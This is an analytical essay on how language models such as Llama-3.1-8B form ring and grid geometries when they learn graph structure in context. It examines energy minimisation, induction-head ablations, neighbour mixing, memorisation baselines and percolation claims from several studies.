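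The order of the waves depends on how quickly the dot products fall with distance. If they fall exponentially, as Karkada and colleagues found for the months, the single cycle always comes first, with up to four times the variance of the double cycle in the limit of many words. So a circle in the first two components is evidence that nearby words have similar vectors, but not that the model minimises anything.

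### Comparing the axes or the plane

On a ring, the cosine and sine with k = 1 have the same eigenvalue, so every unit-length combination of them has the same energy. Each combination is the same wave with a different starting point. The energy therefore determines the plane they span but not the two axes within it. The same is true of the square grid, and Yang and colleagues use this freedom when they rotate their predicted grid slightly to match the one from Llama.

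The theorem's unequal bounds give PC1 more variance than PC2, which stretches the circle into an ellipse, but the long axis of the ellipse can still point in any direction. Scaling each coordinate list to length one, as Park and colleagues do in the proof, turns the ellipse back into a circle.

This affects how one should compare the theorem with data. Park and colleagues took the absolute cosine between each principal component of Llama's representations and the corresponding minimiser. A value of 1 means the two are the same apart from sign.

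| Graph | Layer | PC1 and z(2) | PC2 and z(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square grid | last | 0.950 | 0.954 |
| Ring | 10 | 0.942 | 0.930 |
| Hexagonal lattice | last | 0.745 | 0.755 |

All six values are far above chance. The absolute cosine between two unrelated centred lists averages about 0.27 for ten words, 0.21 for 16 and 0.15 for 30. Still, the values for the ring and the grid are hard to interpret, because a rotation within the correct plane lowers both cosines without making the picture worse. A perfect ring turned by 30° would score 0.87 on both axes, and one turned by 90° would score 0.

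The two cosines in each row of the table are nearly equal, which could result from a rotation within the correct plane or from ordinary noise. The hexagonal lattice is the most doubtful case. If its second and third eigenvalues are equal or close together, its cosines near 0.75 could come from an excellent match rotated by about 41°. They could also mean that only a little over half of each component (0.75² = 0.56) follows the predicted pattern.

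The high scores for the ring and the grid are a little surprising for the same reason. Even if the leading components spanned exactly the right plane, a random rotation within that plane would leave both cosines above 0.93 only about 24% of the time, and Park and colleagues do not mention aligning the axes before the comparison.

Measuring the angles between the planes avoids the problem. The four signed cosines between the two components and the two minimisers form a two-by-two matrix, whose singular values are the cosines of the two angles between the planes. For the perfect ring turned by 30°, the matrix has 0.87 in both diagonal entries and 0.5 and −0.5 in the other two. Both singular values are 1, so both angles are zero, as they should be. jackransome's comparison of runs used distances between planes, which also avoid the problem.

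The published table contains only two of the four cosines, so one can't calculate the angles from it, but it does set limits. Between 89% (0.942²) and 100% of the ring's PC1 lies in the predicted plane, depending on the missing cosine. For the hexagonal lattice, the range for PC1 is 56% to 100%.

### Graphs in separate pieces

The argument so far requires a connected graph. If the graph has several pieces with no edges between them, a pattern can give each piece its own value without differing along any edge. The eigenvalue 0 occurs as many times as the graph has connected pieces, according to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare. Centring removes only one of these patterns.

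The remaining patterns have zero energy, so they are the leading principal components of a minimiser. Park and colleagues point out that these components show which piece a word belongs to, but not its position within that piece. Suppose a ring of ten words loses two edges and splits into a line of four words and a line of six. PC1 is then 0.39 for each of the four words and −0.26 for each of the six. The next smoothest pattern is a half cycle along the line of six, so PC2 values follow the order of those six words and are zero for the other four. If a third edge is missing, the ring is in three pieces, and the ten words occupy only three points in the plot of PC1 against PC2.

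Park and colleagues infer from this that a recognisable picture appears at the moment the model finds a large connected part of the graph. The algebra supports only part of this inference. It shows that a minimiser for a graph in three or more pieces gives no useful picture in two dimensions. But the graph may be connected even when the picture is missing, because the ring pattern may be present in the activations but have less variance than other differences between the words.

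Linking all the words in a ring of ten takes about 19 randomly drawn neighbouring pairs on average, and including every edge takes about 29. If the ring becomes visible only after several hundred words, missing edges in the text are therefore very unlikely to be the reason. The separate pieces would have to exist in the model's record of which words are neighbours, which the theorem gives no way to observe.

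## How attention heads can produce the geometry

A ring appears in the leading components if neighbouring words have similar vectors. Arditi's ICLR blog post, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, suggests that the vectors become similar because some attention heads copy information from the preceding token, which is always a neighbour in a random walk. On this account, the model uses these heads to predict the next word, and the grid in the plots is a by-product.

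### Induction circuits

The heads belong to an induction circuit, which predicts B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, linked this mechanism to in-context learning in general. Suppose a walk contains *apple bird* and later returns to *apple*. The circuit works in two steps:

1. At *bird*, a previous-token head copies information about *apple* into the vector, which now carries both words.
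2. At the second *apple*, an induction head in a later layer looks for positions whose preceding word was *apple*. It finds *bird* and raises the probability that *bird* comes next.

According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), these two kinds of head are enough to produce the behaviour in a small two-layer model, but the mechanism in larger models is more complex. The circuit works without a map of the graph because it recalls words that have followed *apple* in the walk, all of which are neighbours of *apple* and therefore valid answers. If both *bird* and *house* have followed it, the model can divide the probability between them.

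The ring experiment is harder for such a circuit because its input is a list of random pairs. Half the time, a word comes first in its pair and is followed by a neighbour. The other half of the time it comes second, and the next word is a neighbour only one time in five. A circuit that recalled all successors equally would therefore have a rule-following accuracy of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 on a ring of ten. A model could do better by favouring the most frequent successors, since each neighbour makes up about 30% of a word's successors and every other word only about 5%. It could also keep track of where pairs begin. Arditi tested only the four-by-four grid, where this complication doesn't arise.

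### Removing the heads

Arditi used a method from Olsson and colleagues to find the relevant heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The model reads a sequence of 32 random tokens twice in a row. During the repeat, an induction head should attend to the token that followed the current token's first occurrence, which is 31 positions back. A head's induction score is its average attention to that position, and its previous-token score is its average attention to the previous position. Arditi ranked all 1,024 heads by each score and set the outputs of the top heads to zero. As a control, he did the same to random heads outside the top 32 of either list. The accuracies below are approximate values after a long context, averaged over 16 walks.

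| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | yes |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 | not reported |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 | not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 | yes |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | not reported |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 | no |

For comparison, a model using only word frequencies would score about 0.21 on this grid. As the context grew, accuracy still rose without the induction heads but levelled off without the previous-token heads.

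The most informative result comes from removing the top 32 induction heads. The grid stays intact, but the model gives valid neighbours less than half of the probability, so a recognisable grid in the class means isn't enough for good predictions. Removing the previous-token heads is harder to interpret because it destroys the grid and also deprives the induction heads of the information they need to find earlier occurrences of the current token. Accuracy would fall whether or not the model used the grid.

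The conference abstract states that induction circuits can "fully" explain performance, but only that the geometry "could result" from mixing. The ablations don't quite support the first claim, since they leave accuracy at 0.30 to 0.40. The remaining accuracy may come from induction heads with lower scores or from some other mechanism.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a clearer result on a different synthetic task. Removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while a model with 3 billion parameters stayed somewhat above it. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. This is evidence that induction heads matter for in-context prediction, but the experiment did not test what produces a grid or ring.

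### One round of neighbour mixing

When a previous-token head is active, the vector at each position becomes a mixture of the current word and the one before it. In a long walk, each neighbour of a word precedes it equally often. The class mean is therefore roughly the word's own vector plus the average of its neighbours' vectors.

Arditi tested whether this is enough to produce a grid. He gave each of the 16 words a vector of 4,096 random numbers, drawn independently from a normal distribution. The first two principal components of these vectors showed only a shapeless cloud. He then applied the mixing rule once:

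new vector of word i = e_i + (1/|N(i)|) Σ e_j, summed over the neighbours j in N(i),

where e_i is the word's random vector and |N(i)| is its number of neighbours. The same plot now showed a clear grid. The toy model has no training and makes no predictions, so a grid in the leading components can't by itself be evidence that a model has understood the graph.

In Llama, the individual vectors form one cluster for each preceding word, which also fits the account. A model that stored a single updated vector for *math* would not produce these clusters.

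We can also calculate exactly the principal components that the mixing rule predicts if we treat the random vectors as equal in length and at right angles to one another, which is a good approximation in 4,096 dimensions. One round of mixing raises the share of variance in the grid's first two components from 13% to 37%. It also makes the gap between the two middle columns about twice as wide as the outer gaps, compared with 1.41 times in the plain spectral embedding. The toy model produces this distortion without any difference in word frequency, whereas Park and colleagues attributed the wide middle of Llama's grid to the inner words being more frequent.

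### The ring of ten words

The calculation is simpler for a ring, because mixing doesn't change the shape of its waves. We calculated the figures here from the mixing formula; they don't come from a published experiment. For a wave with k full cycles around a ring of ten words, the average of the two neighbouring values is cos(2πk/10) times the value at the word itself. Adding that average therefore multiplies the wave by 1 + cos(2πk/10). Variance is proportional to the square of this factor.

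Before mixing, ten random vectors have about equal variance in each of the nine directions that remain after centring, so the first two components account for 2/9 of the variance, or about 22%.

In a list of random pairs, half of a word's occurrences follow a neighbour and the other half follow a word drawn at random from the whole ring. On average, the randomly drawn words add the same vector to every class mean, and centring removes it. The factor is then 1 + ½cos(2πk/10).

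| Cycles (k) | Number of patterns | Variance of each, no mixing | Variance of each, random walk | Variance of each, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3.27 | 1.97 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.71 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Total | 9 | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| Share of the first two components | | 22.2% | 59.5% | 43.8% |

With a walk, the k = 1 pair accounts for (3.27 + 3.27)/11 = 59.5% of the variance. With random pairs it accounts for 43.8%, which is still the largest share. The ring that Park and colleagues found is therefore compatible with simple mixing, even though their list of pairs is not a walk. Other things being equal, a ring made from pairs should be noisier than one made from a walk, because its leading pattern is only about 1.5 times as strong as the next one, compared with 1.9 times for a walk.

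### What a real head adds

Arditi concedes that the toy model simplifies what a head does. A real head multiplies the previous token's vector by fixed matrices before adding it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the result can vary in only 128 of 4,096 directions, so a single head can't copy its input unchanged. The toy model also leaves out the MLPs and uses one mixing step in place of many layers.

The first simplification affects which words' class means overlap. Suppose the head moves the copied vector into directions that the words' own vectors don't use. The class mean of *apple* then contains the original vector of *apple* and a moved copy of *bird*, while the class mean of *bird* contains the original vector of *bird* and a moved copy of *apple*. These two means have nothing in common, but the means of words two steps apart both contain a moved copy of the neighbour between them.

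For the ring of ten, if translation preserves lengths and angles, the variance of the wave with k cycles is now proportional to 1 + cos²(2πk/10). The alternating wave (k = 5) is the strongest, with a value of 2, and the waves with one and four cycles tie at 1.65. PC1 would separate every second word from the others, and a plot of PC1 and PC2 would show no ring.

Real heads need to preserve only a little of the original direction to avoid this. If the copied vector has the same length as the original, the ring ranks first once the cosine of the angle between them exceeds about 0.1. Several heads together, or later layers, could also make up for a smaller cosine. Arditi did not measure this cosine in Llama's previous-token heads, which would directly test whether they mix vectors as the toy model requires.

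### Averaging over context and layers

Arditi acknowledges another difficulty, which is that previous-token heads are active from the start of a text but the grid appears clearly only after many tokens. For a fuller account, he points to Yang and colleagues, who prove that repeated averaging favours smooth patterns. They call the process double convergence because the vectors converge both as the context grows and from one layer to the next.

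The theory uses a simplified transformer. In each layer, every position takes a weighted average of the vectors at the current and earlier positions, and a function such as an MLP then transforms the result. The attention weights are given in advance, whereas in a real transformer they depend on the vectors. This avoids the problem of the vectors and the attention weights determining each other, but it means the theory does not explain how the model comes to attend to the right words.

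The argument about context uses three definitions:

- In a *good sequence*, the vectors of each word approach a limit that depends only on the word. At position k, the distance from this limit is at most γ/√k for some constant γ.
- A *nice attention map* does not concentrate on the beginning of the text. At position k, the first j positions together receive at most ψj/k of the attention, for some constant ψ.
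- A nice attention map *reflects* a function f if a position with word x attends only to words in the set f(x), in proportion to how often each has occurred. The error in each proportion may be at most ψ/√k.

Theorem 1 says that, with a probability of at least 0.999 over the random walk, such a map turns one good sequence into another. The new limit for word x is

z′_x = Σ π_y z_y / Σ π_y, with both sums over the words y in f(x),

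where z_y is the old limit of word y and π_y is the long-run share of the walk spent at it. If f(x) contains the neighbours of x, each word thus receives an average of its neighbours. On a ring, where a long walk visits all words equally often, this is the plain average of two vectors.

Yang and colleagues follow the limits through the layers by assuming that attention is a mixture of four types. A position attends to earlier occurrences of its own word (type A), to neighbours (type B), to any word (type O) or to the first token in the text (type T). The first token often receives spare attention, and is then called an attention sink. In the limit, types O and T add the same vector to every word, so centring removes their effect and only types A and B change the differences between words.

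The relevant matrix is M = D^(−1/2)WD^(−1/2), where W has entry π_xπ_y for neighbours x and y and zero elsewhere, and D is the diagonal matrix of W's row sums. Each layer multiplies a pattern by ρ_A + ρ_B μ, where ρ_A and ρ_B are the shares of attention of types A and B, and μ is the pattern's eigenvalue under M. On a ring of n nodes, a wave with k cycles has μ = cos(2πk/n), so smoother waves have larger eigenvalues.

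Two more definitions account for the MLPs and the speed of convergence. A *great mapping* changes the size of a chosen group of patterns by a factor between two fixed positive bounds, so it can't wipe out the smooth patterns or amplify the rough ones without limit. The *spectral gap* is the ratio between the eigenvalues on either side of the cutoff between the patterns to keep and the rest.

By Theorem 2, with probability at least 0.99, the remaining patterns shrink to zero relative to the kept ones as first the context and then the number of layers grows. This requires every layer to weaken the remaining patterns by at least a fixed proportion, after allowing for the MLPs. The printed condition inverts part of the ratio, but the proof makes the intended meaning clear. The theorem excludes the constant pattern, which centring removes.

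Repeating the mixing rule on the ring shows the effect. The last column is the Dirichlet energy divided by the total squared length of the centred vectors.

| Rounds of mixing | Share of variance in the ring's plane | Energy per unit of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 2.22 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.91 |
| 2 | 77% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 87% | 0.51 |
| 4 | 93% | 0.45 |
| Limit | 100% | 0.38 |

The energy falls towards 0.38 rather than zero because the surviving pattern is the single cycle, whose values still differ between neighbours. Yang and colleagues use this to explain why the energy in Llama falls without vanishing. They also attribute the loss of the words' ordinary meanings to averaging, which suppresses differences in meaning that change abruptly from one word to the next around the ring. A difference that happened to vary slowly would survive.

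The main theorem leaves out residual connections, which add each position's old vector to its new one. With them, the multiplier becomes 1 + ρ_A + ρ_B μ. Yang and colleagues show that this slows convergence. On the ring, if 10% of attention goes to the same word and 30% to neighbours, each layer weakens the double cycle relative to the single cycle by 44% without residual connections and by 11% with them.

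Residual connections also help smooth patterns outlast one that alternates between neighbours. Every step on the four-by-four grid or the ring of ten moves between two halves of the graph, like the black and white squares of a chessboard. A pattern that is positive on one half and negative on the other has μ = −1, so averaging over neighbours reverses its sign but doesn't shrink it. With type B attention alone, this alternating pattern would outlast the smooth pattern that forms the ring. On the ring of ten, type A attention has to be at least about a tenth as strong as type B to prevent this, and a residual connection always supplies more than that.

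### How well the assumptions match Llama

Yang and colleagues found that more than 72% of Llama's attention is of type A, B or T. They left out type O because it includes every position. The figure is well above the roughly 28% that even attention would give to a word and its neighbours on the four-by-four grid. But type T attention goes to the first token whatever the graph is, so the total could be high even if little attention followed the graph. The measurement also covers only which words receive attention, while Theorem 1 requires the attention to be divided among them in the right proportions.

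In a walk, a previous-token head always attends to a neighbour of the current word, so it counts as type B. But at any one position it gives all its attention to a single neighbour, and the theorem requires it to divide its attention among all of them. Its output therefore depends on the preceding word, as Arditi's clusters show at the end of a 1,400-token walk. In a good sequence, these clusters should eventually merge.

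Induction heads match the theory more closely, because they can attend to many earlier neighbours at once. They also work only after the text has shown which words follow which, and this could help explain why the grid appears late. However, the grid remained when Arditi removed the top 32 induction heads. The theory's averaging may still describe the class means, since averaging over a word's occurrences also averages over the words before it.

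The two kinds of averaging produce different distortions. In Theorem 1, more frequent neighbours count for more, and in the limit the middle gap of the four-by-four grid is about 1.3 times the outer gaps. Previous-token heads give each neighbour equal weight in the class mean. Repeating this averaging many times makes the middle gap 1.63 times as wide as the outer gaps, and a single round makes it about twice as wide. A middle gap above 1.41 times the outer gaps in Llama would be evidence for equal weights, but neither group reports the ratio.

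Yang and colleagues also tested a prediction about noise. They made the walk jump to a random word at 1% of its steps and counted transitions between non-neighbours in a sliding window of 500 tokens. The error rate in the input stayed the same throughout, but the errors in the model's output disappeared once the context was long enough. They take this as support for a bias towards smooth patterns, but simply counting which words follow which would give the same result. If *bird* has followed *apple* dozens of times and *phone* has followed it once by mistake, a model that predicts the most frequent successors won't predict *phone*.

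One part of the approach, replacing context-dependent attention with fixed averages, has better evidence. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, averaged each head's attention from one token to another over ordinary text. They started with the input vectors and applied these averages and the model's own MLPs layer by layer. Without fitting any parameters, they reproduced how each token's mean vector changes through the layers in models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B. A version based on how often words occur together did worse.

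This makes it more plausible that averages can describe class means in a deep model with real MLPs. But Adler and colleagues found larger departures from the averages in prompts that required more learning from context. Graph tracing depends entirely on such learning, so averages from ordinary text can't replace the attention that Yang and colleagues assume.

### An attempt to reconcile the two accounts

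jackransome replicated the grid and then asked whether removing it would harm the predictions. The experiment used the same words in the same places throughout. jackransome took the first two principal components from each of ten runs, applied PCA to these 20 directions and kept the top three, which accounted for 93.3% of their variation. Removing this three-dimensional subspace from the activations in ten walks of 1,500 tokens lowered the average accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%. Removing a random three-dimensional subspace left it at 89.7%.

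Next, jackransome removed what they call copy heads, both alone and together with the subspace. These appear to be Arditi's previous-token heads, since removing the top 32 lowered accuracy to 28%, close to Arditi's 30%. Removing the subspace as well lowered it to 20%. The two effects also seemed to add together when only the top two heads were removed. jackransome concludes that the geometry accounts for much, but not all, of how the copy heads help with prediction, and that other parts of the model also help build it.

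This would place the truth between Park and colleagues, who give the geometry a role in the predictions, and Arditi, who regards it as a by-product. (jackransome also writes that removing induction heads destroyed the geometry in Arditi's experiment, but only the removal of previous-token heads did so.)

The random subspace is a weak control, however. In the toy model, the leading directions are weighted sums of the words' own vectors. Removing two of them takes away, on average, an eighth of the squared length of a word's original vector, while removing a random three-dimensional subspace from 4,096 dimensions takes away less than 0.1%. Some of the accuracy could therefore be lost because the words become harder to tell apart, which would hinder even an induction circuit that didn't use the grid. Removing three of the lower components of the class means would be a fairer comparison.

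The same problem affects the combined experiment. Removing the heads leaves the words' own vectors in place, so removing the subspace can lower accuracy further even if no other part of the model builds a grid. The final accuracy of 20% is also no better than chance. jackransome gives chance as 18.8%, but a random walk visits words with many neighbours more often, which raises the score of a uniform guess among the 16 words to 19.8%.

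jackransome's comparison of different arrangements gives neighbour mixing clearer support. The planes of the leading components were barely aligned when the same words moved to new places, which jackransome had not expected. If the model simply adjusted each word's existing vector, the same words should give similar planes. With neighbour mixing, the directions depend on who each word's neighbours are. The toy model predicts an average distance of about 1.32 between the planes in this case, and 1.41 when the words are new as well, which fits the slight alignment that jackransome found.

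In all these experiments, a model can solve the task by recalling which word came next. Arditi notes this limitation and cites Lepori and colleagues, who found that models struggle to use the same representations in other tasks. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* reports that worked examples help. Kowalyshyn and colleagues challenge the copying account more directly, using prompts that mix walks on two graphs.

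## How the geometry and the accuracy grow with context

The ring and the grid appear only after enough context. For Llama-3.1-8B, Park and colleagues plotted the Dirichlet energy of the class means at several layers, along with rule-following accuracy, against context length. For the four-by-four grid, the ring of ten and the hexagonal lattice of 30 words, the energy falls as the context grows and reaches its minimum shortly before accuracy begins to rise quickly. They found the same order in the four other models they tried.

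Park and colleagues infer that the model learns the graph's structure before it can make valid predictions. They propose that the model internally minimises an energy, so that this energy decays as the context grows.

### Why the energy might fall first

Raw energy depends on the scale of the vectors, so Park and colleagues repeated the measurement after centring the vectors and scaling them to a standard variance. The curves looked similar but were noisier, especially for the rings.

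Averaging also lowers the energy. Until the context reaches 50 tokens, each class mean includes every occurrence of the word so far, so it averages more vectors as the context grows. With 16 prompts and 16 words, each mean averages about five vectors after five tokens and 50 after 50 tokens. Random differences between occurrences therefore add about a tenth as much to the squared distance between two class means at 50 tokens as at five. The energy would drop over the first 50 tokens even if the model learned nothing, but averaging can't explain a later drop.

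The late rise in accuracy may partly reflect the scale on which it is plotted. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token and converts these scores into probabilities. Suppose the log odds of a valid neighbour (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of everything else) start at −6 and rise by 1.5 with each doubling of the context. The probability then goes from 0.002 to 0.01, 0.05, 0.18, 0.50 and 0.82. The first three doublings add less than 0.2 and the next two add more than 0.6, even though the log odds rise by the same amount each time.

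Logits avoid this problem. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) measured them in Gemma-2-27B on a six-by-six grid, at five context lengths from 64 to 1,024 tokens. The gap between the logits of neighbouring words and those of other words widened as the context grew.

They also measured how sharply the path from each token's vector to the next bends. "Straightening" is the amount by which the average bend is smaller than in the first layer. It increased with context in the middle layers, and its correlation with the neighbours' logits across the five context lengths was 0.99. This is weak evidence of a direct link, because two quantities that both rise with context will correlate strongly across five averages whatever connects them. The result also doesn't contradict the lag that Park and colleagues saw, because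 straightness and energy are different measures.

Even a real lag wouldn't show that the geometry causes the accuracy. Both could depend on the amount of text, and accurate predictions could need more of it. In the account given by *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, for example, previous-token heads can draw neighbours together from the start of a walk, while induction heads can't contribute until a word repeats. The energy would then fall before the accuracy rose, even if the model didn't use the geometry to make predictions.

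### The memorisation baseline

Park and colleagues considered the simpler explanation that accuracy rises because the model copies a word's neighbours from earlier in the text. Their "memorisation solution" scores 1 if the current word has already appeared and 0 if it hasn't.

The expected score follows from a short calculation. If each word in the context is an independent draw from n equally likely words, the chance that one draw misses the current word is (n − 1)/n. All l draws miss it with probability ((n − 1)/n)^l, so the chance that it has appeared at least once is

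p₁ = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l.

A stricter copying rule might require the word to appear at least twice. The chance that it appears exactly once is l(1/n)((n − 1)/n)^(l−1), and subtracting this from p₁ gives p₂, the chance of at least two appearances.

For n = 50 and l = 50, p₁ is 1 − 0.98^50 = 0.64 and p₂ is 0.26. The last column of the table below shows a hypothetical third copier, which gives a word's observed neighbours a total probability of k/(k + 9) after the word has appeared k times. For simplicity, the column uses the average value of k, l/50.

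| Context length (l) | Seen once (p₁) | Seen twice (p₂) | Hesitant copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 800 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

Park and colleagues compared p₁ and p₂ with Llama's accuracy on a ring of 50 words and a grid of 25. Neither curve matched the accuracy. They concluded that memorisation can't explain the results and that the model is probably doing something more interesting.

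The mismatch rules out only copiers that become perfect after one or two sightings. The hesitant copier has no map of the graph either, yet its curve lies far below both baselines and takes much longer to rise. Some hesitation is expected in a language model, since one appearance of *apple bird* is little reason to override its training on what follows *apple*.

On hexagonal lattices with 48, 70, 126 and 286 words, Llama's accuracy was generally lower than both baselines. Park and colleagues suggest that a different process may be at work there. But we would expect imperfect copying to score below perfect copying, so these results are even weaker evidence against the simple explanation than a curve of a different shape would be.

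A score above the baselines wouldn't rule out copying either, at least on a grid. Every step of a walk can be reversed, so the word just before the current one is always a valid prediction. A model that always predicted that word would score 1 from the second word onwards without remembering anything older. Llama evidently doesn't do this consistently from the start, because its accuracy begins low.

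The formula's errors also differ between the two kinds of input. On a five-by-five grid, a walk returns to the word it left two positions earlier 31% of the time, whereas independent draws would repeat one of the last two words 8% of the time. For a ring presented as random pairs, the formula gives almost exactly how often words recur (0.64 at l = 50 by either calculation), but it overstates how useful one sighting is. Half of a word's successors in such a list are random, so repeating one of them would give a valid neighbour only 52% of the time on a ring of 50.

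### Better reference curves and a test with repeats

Kapl and colleagues use copying curves more cautiously. They mainly study two ways of building deep models. A depth-grown model starts with a few layers and duplicates some of them during training, while a looped model runs the same block of layers more than once. They compare both with ordinary models at three sizes, from 360 million to 3 billion parameters, and their tests include graph tracing on three-by-three and four-by-four grids.

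Kapl and colleagues ran 200 trials, each with a new placement of words and new walks, one from every starting word. As a rough way to select frequent words, they used the 64 nouns with the lowest token numbers in a pool of 250. For their reference curves, they counted how often the current word had already started a step, once or twice, in the walks themselves, which avoids assuming independent draws. They say these curves show when copying becomes possible and are not upper bounds on what a model can learn about the graph.

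The graph-tracing results are accuracy curves for each size and grid, with no stated conclusion about which kind of model does better. The 200 trials measure variation between placements and walks, but each model was trained only once, so a gap between two curves could also come from chance differences in training.

Experiments on ordinary text with the same models provide some indirect evidence on copying. Kapl and colleagues replaced the outputs of 9% of the attention heads with their averages. Doing this to induction heads harmed next-token prediction more at later positions in the text, while the harm from doing it to heads that carry a summary of the task from worked examples mostly levelled off. Copying can therefore contribute more as a text gets longer, which is compatible with a slow rise in accuracy on graphs.

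Hosseini and colleagues tried to separate copying from knowledge of the graph more directly. They tested the model on five-word walks near the end of a long context and kept every four-word stretch of those walks out of the earlier text. In another condition, the same five words appeared once near the beginning. This repeat changed the neighbours' logits by only a tenth of a standard deviation, and they conclude that the model uses a learned representation of the graph rather than relying on copying alone.

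The test is evidence against copying that depends on matching long sequences. It provides little evidence about an induction circuit, which needs only a single earlier step from *apple* to *bird*. A six-by-six grid has 60 edges, or 120 possible steps counting both directions. In a walk of 1,024 words, each step occurs between eight and nine times on average, and one more occurrence should make little difference to a model that copies single steps.

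### The two phases and the power law

Llama's accuracy rises very slowly at first, then much more steeply, when plotted against the logarithm of context length. Park and colleagues fitted two straight lines to this rise and took the point where the lines meet as the transition. They repeated this on m × m grids and found that the context length at the transition grows as a power law in m, in proportion to m raised to a fixed exponent. Hexagonal lattices gave a similar result, and accuracy also rose suddenly on rings of different sizes.

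Two straight lines fitted to a smooth curve will still meet somewhere. The hesitant copier has no transition, but it gains 0.05 when the context doubles from 25 to 50 words and 0.16 when it doubles from 200 to 400, so the second of two lines fitted to its rise would also be steeper. The two lines would be evidence of a real break only if they fit clearly better than a smooth S-shaped curve.

The power law has an equally ordinary explanation. The hesitant copier reaches 0.5 when each word has appeared nine times, which takes 9n words of context, or 9m² on an m × m grid. Any rule that depends only on how often each word has appeared will give an exponent in m of about 2. (Park and colleagues describe m as the number of nodes, but an m × m grid has m² nodes, so the exponent per node would be 1.) They do not report the exponent in their text. An exponent well away from 2 would be more informative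 than the power law itself, because it would mean that larger graphs need more or fewer appearances of each word.

### Percolation

Park and colleagues draw their own suggestion from percolation theory, which studies how connections spread through a network. Bond percolation starts with unlinked nodes and fills in edges at random. At first, only small clusters form. Once the share of filled edges passes a threshold, which is one half on an infinite square grid, a single cluster connects a large part of the network. Its size grows continuously from zero, but its rate of growth changes suddenly at the threshold. Physicists call this a second-order transition.

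Park and colleagues suggest that Llama collects edges as it reads and that its accuracy rises sharply once enough of them connect. This draws on the earlier result that a minimiser of the Dirichlet energy does not usefully represent a graph with many disconnected parts. They call the analogy loose. Their graphs are small, which blurs any threshold, and they say that a proper test of the scaling would need graphs whose sizes differ by a factor of at least 100. In their comparison with memorisation, the largest hexagonal lattice is only six times the size of the smallest.

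Another difficulty is that the edges a walk has crossed always form one connected piece, since the walk joins them. So any separate clusters on a grid would have to be in the model's own record of the edges.

Pairs drawn from a ring form separate clusters, but a ring has no percolation threshold at one half of its edges. Two missing edges are enough to split it, so a large ring becomes connected only when almost every edge is present. For 50 words, half of the edges have appeared after about 35 random pairs, while linking all the words takes about 175. If percolation were the cause, the context needed for the transition on rings should grow roughly as n log n, slightly faster than the number of words n. On grids with randomly drawn edges, it would grow in proportion to n, as counting also predicts, so rings would better test whether percolation is the cause.

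The timing also doesn't match. The theorem about disconnected graphs covers the energy and the principal components, but the break is in the accuracy, which rises sharply after the energy has reached its minimum. Joining the pieces may produce the geometry, but something else must explain why the predictions improve later.

### Geometry that fades

More context does not always improve the geometry. Lepori and colleagues tracked the normalised energy and the distance correlation, which compares distances between class means with the number of steps between the words on the graph. On a five-by-five grid in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, averaged over 50 placements of the words, the energy fell and the correlation rose with more context, as expected. But in OLMo 2, the geometry of a 16-word line formed quickly and then collapsed much later in the text. Results on the five-by-five grid were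 also less regular for the smallest Gemma.

Lepori and colleagues then averaged each model's distance correlation over its last and third-to-last layers and found the context length at which this average was highest. The values below are for prompts that placed the word list in the model's own reply.

| Model | 16-word line | 25-word line | 4 × 4 grid | 5 × 5 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27B | 1,200 | 1,350 | 350 | 650 |
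| Gemma 3, 12B | 450 | 500 | 850 | 1,550 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 1,300 | 1,500 | 300 | 100 |
| OLMo 2, 13B | 150 | 200 | 100 | 800 |

The larger graph has the later peak in seven of the eight comparisons, which agrees in direction with Park and colleagues' result, but the amounts vary too much for one scaling rule. Going from 16 to 25 words multiplies the length at the peak by about 1.1 for lines in the largest Gemma and by 8 for grids in OLMo. A peak is also less stable than the start of a rise, because a small fluctuation on a flat curve can move it a long way. For the 16-word line in OLMo, moving the list to the user's message shifted the peak from 150 to 1,400.

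The collapse in OLMo is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis that energy simply decays as the context grows. It also goes against the theory of Yang and colleagues, in which each word's vectors settle towards a limit as the text gets longer. Neither theory has to hold for every model, but OLMo's collapse offers a way to test whether the geometry matters for prediction. If OLMo continued to predict valid neighbours after its line had collapsed, it could not be relying on that arrangement. Lepori and colleagues plot only the two measures of geometry over this stretch, not the accuracy needed to settle the question.

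## When two orderings compete

The days of the week have a useful order before the model reads the text, unlike the words that Park and colleagues placed on rings and grids. Park and colleagues also tested a list of pairs that contradicts this order by putting Monday next to Thursday, and the calendar order stayed in the leading components. Kowalyshyn and colleagues set up a different conflict, in which a single text contains walks on two graphs.

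### The calendar circle

Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle even when the prompt doesn't call for it. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the circle with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden representation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. They grouped similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and ran PCA on the result. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days appeared in calendar order around a circle in one group, and the months did the same in another. The circle was usually in PC2 and PC3, because PC1 measured how strongly the whole group was active.

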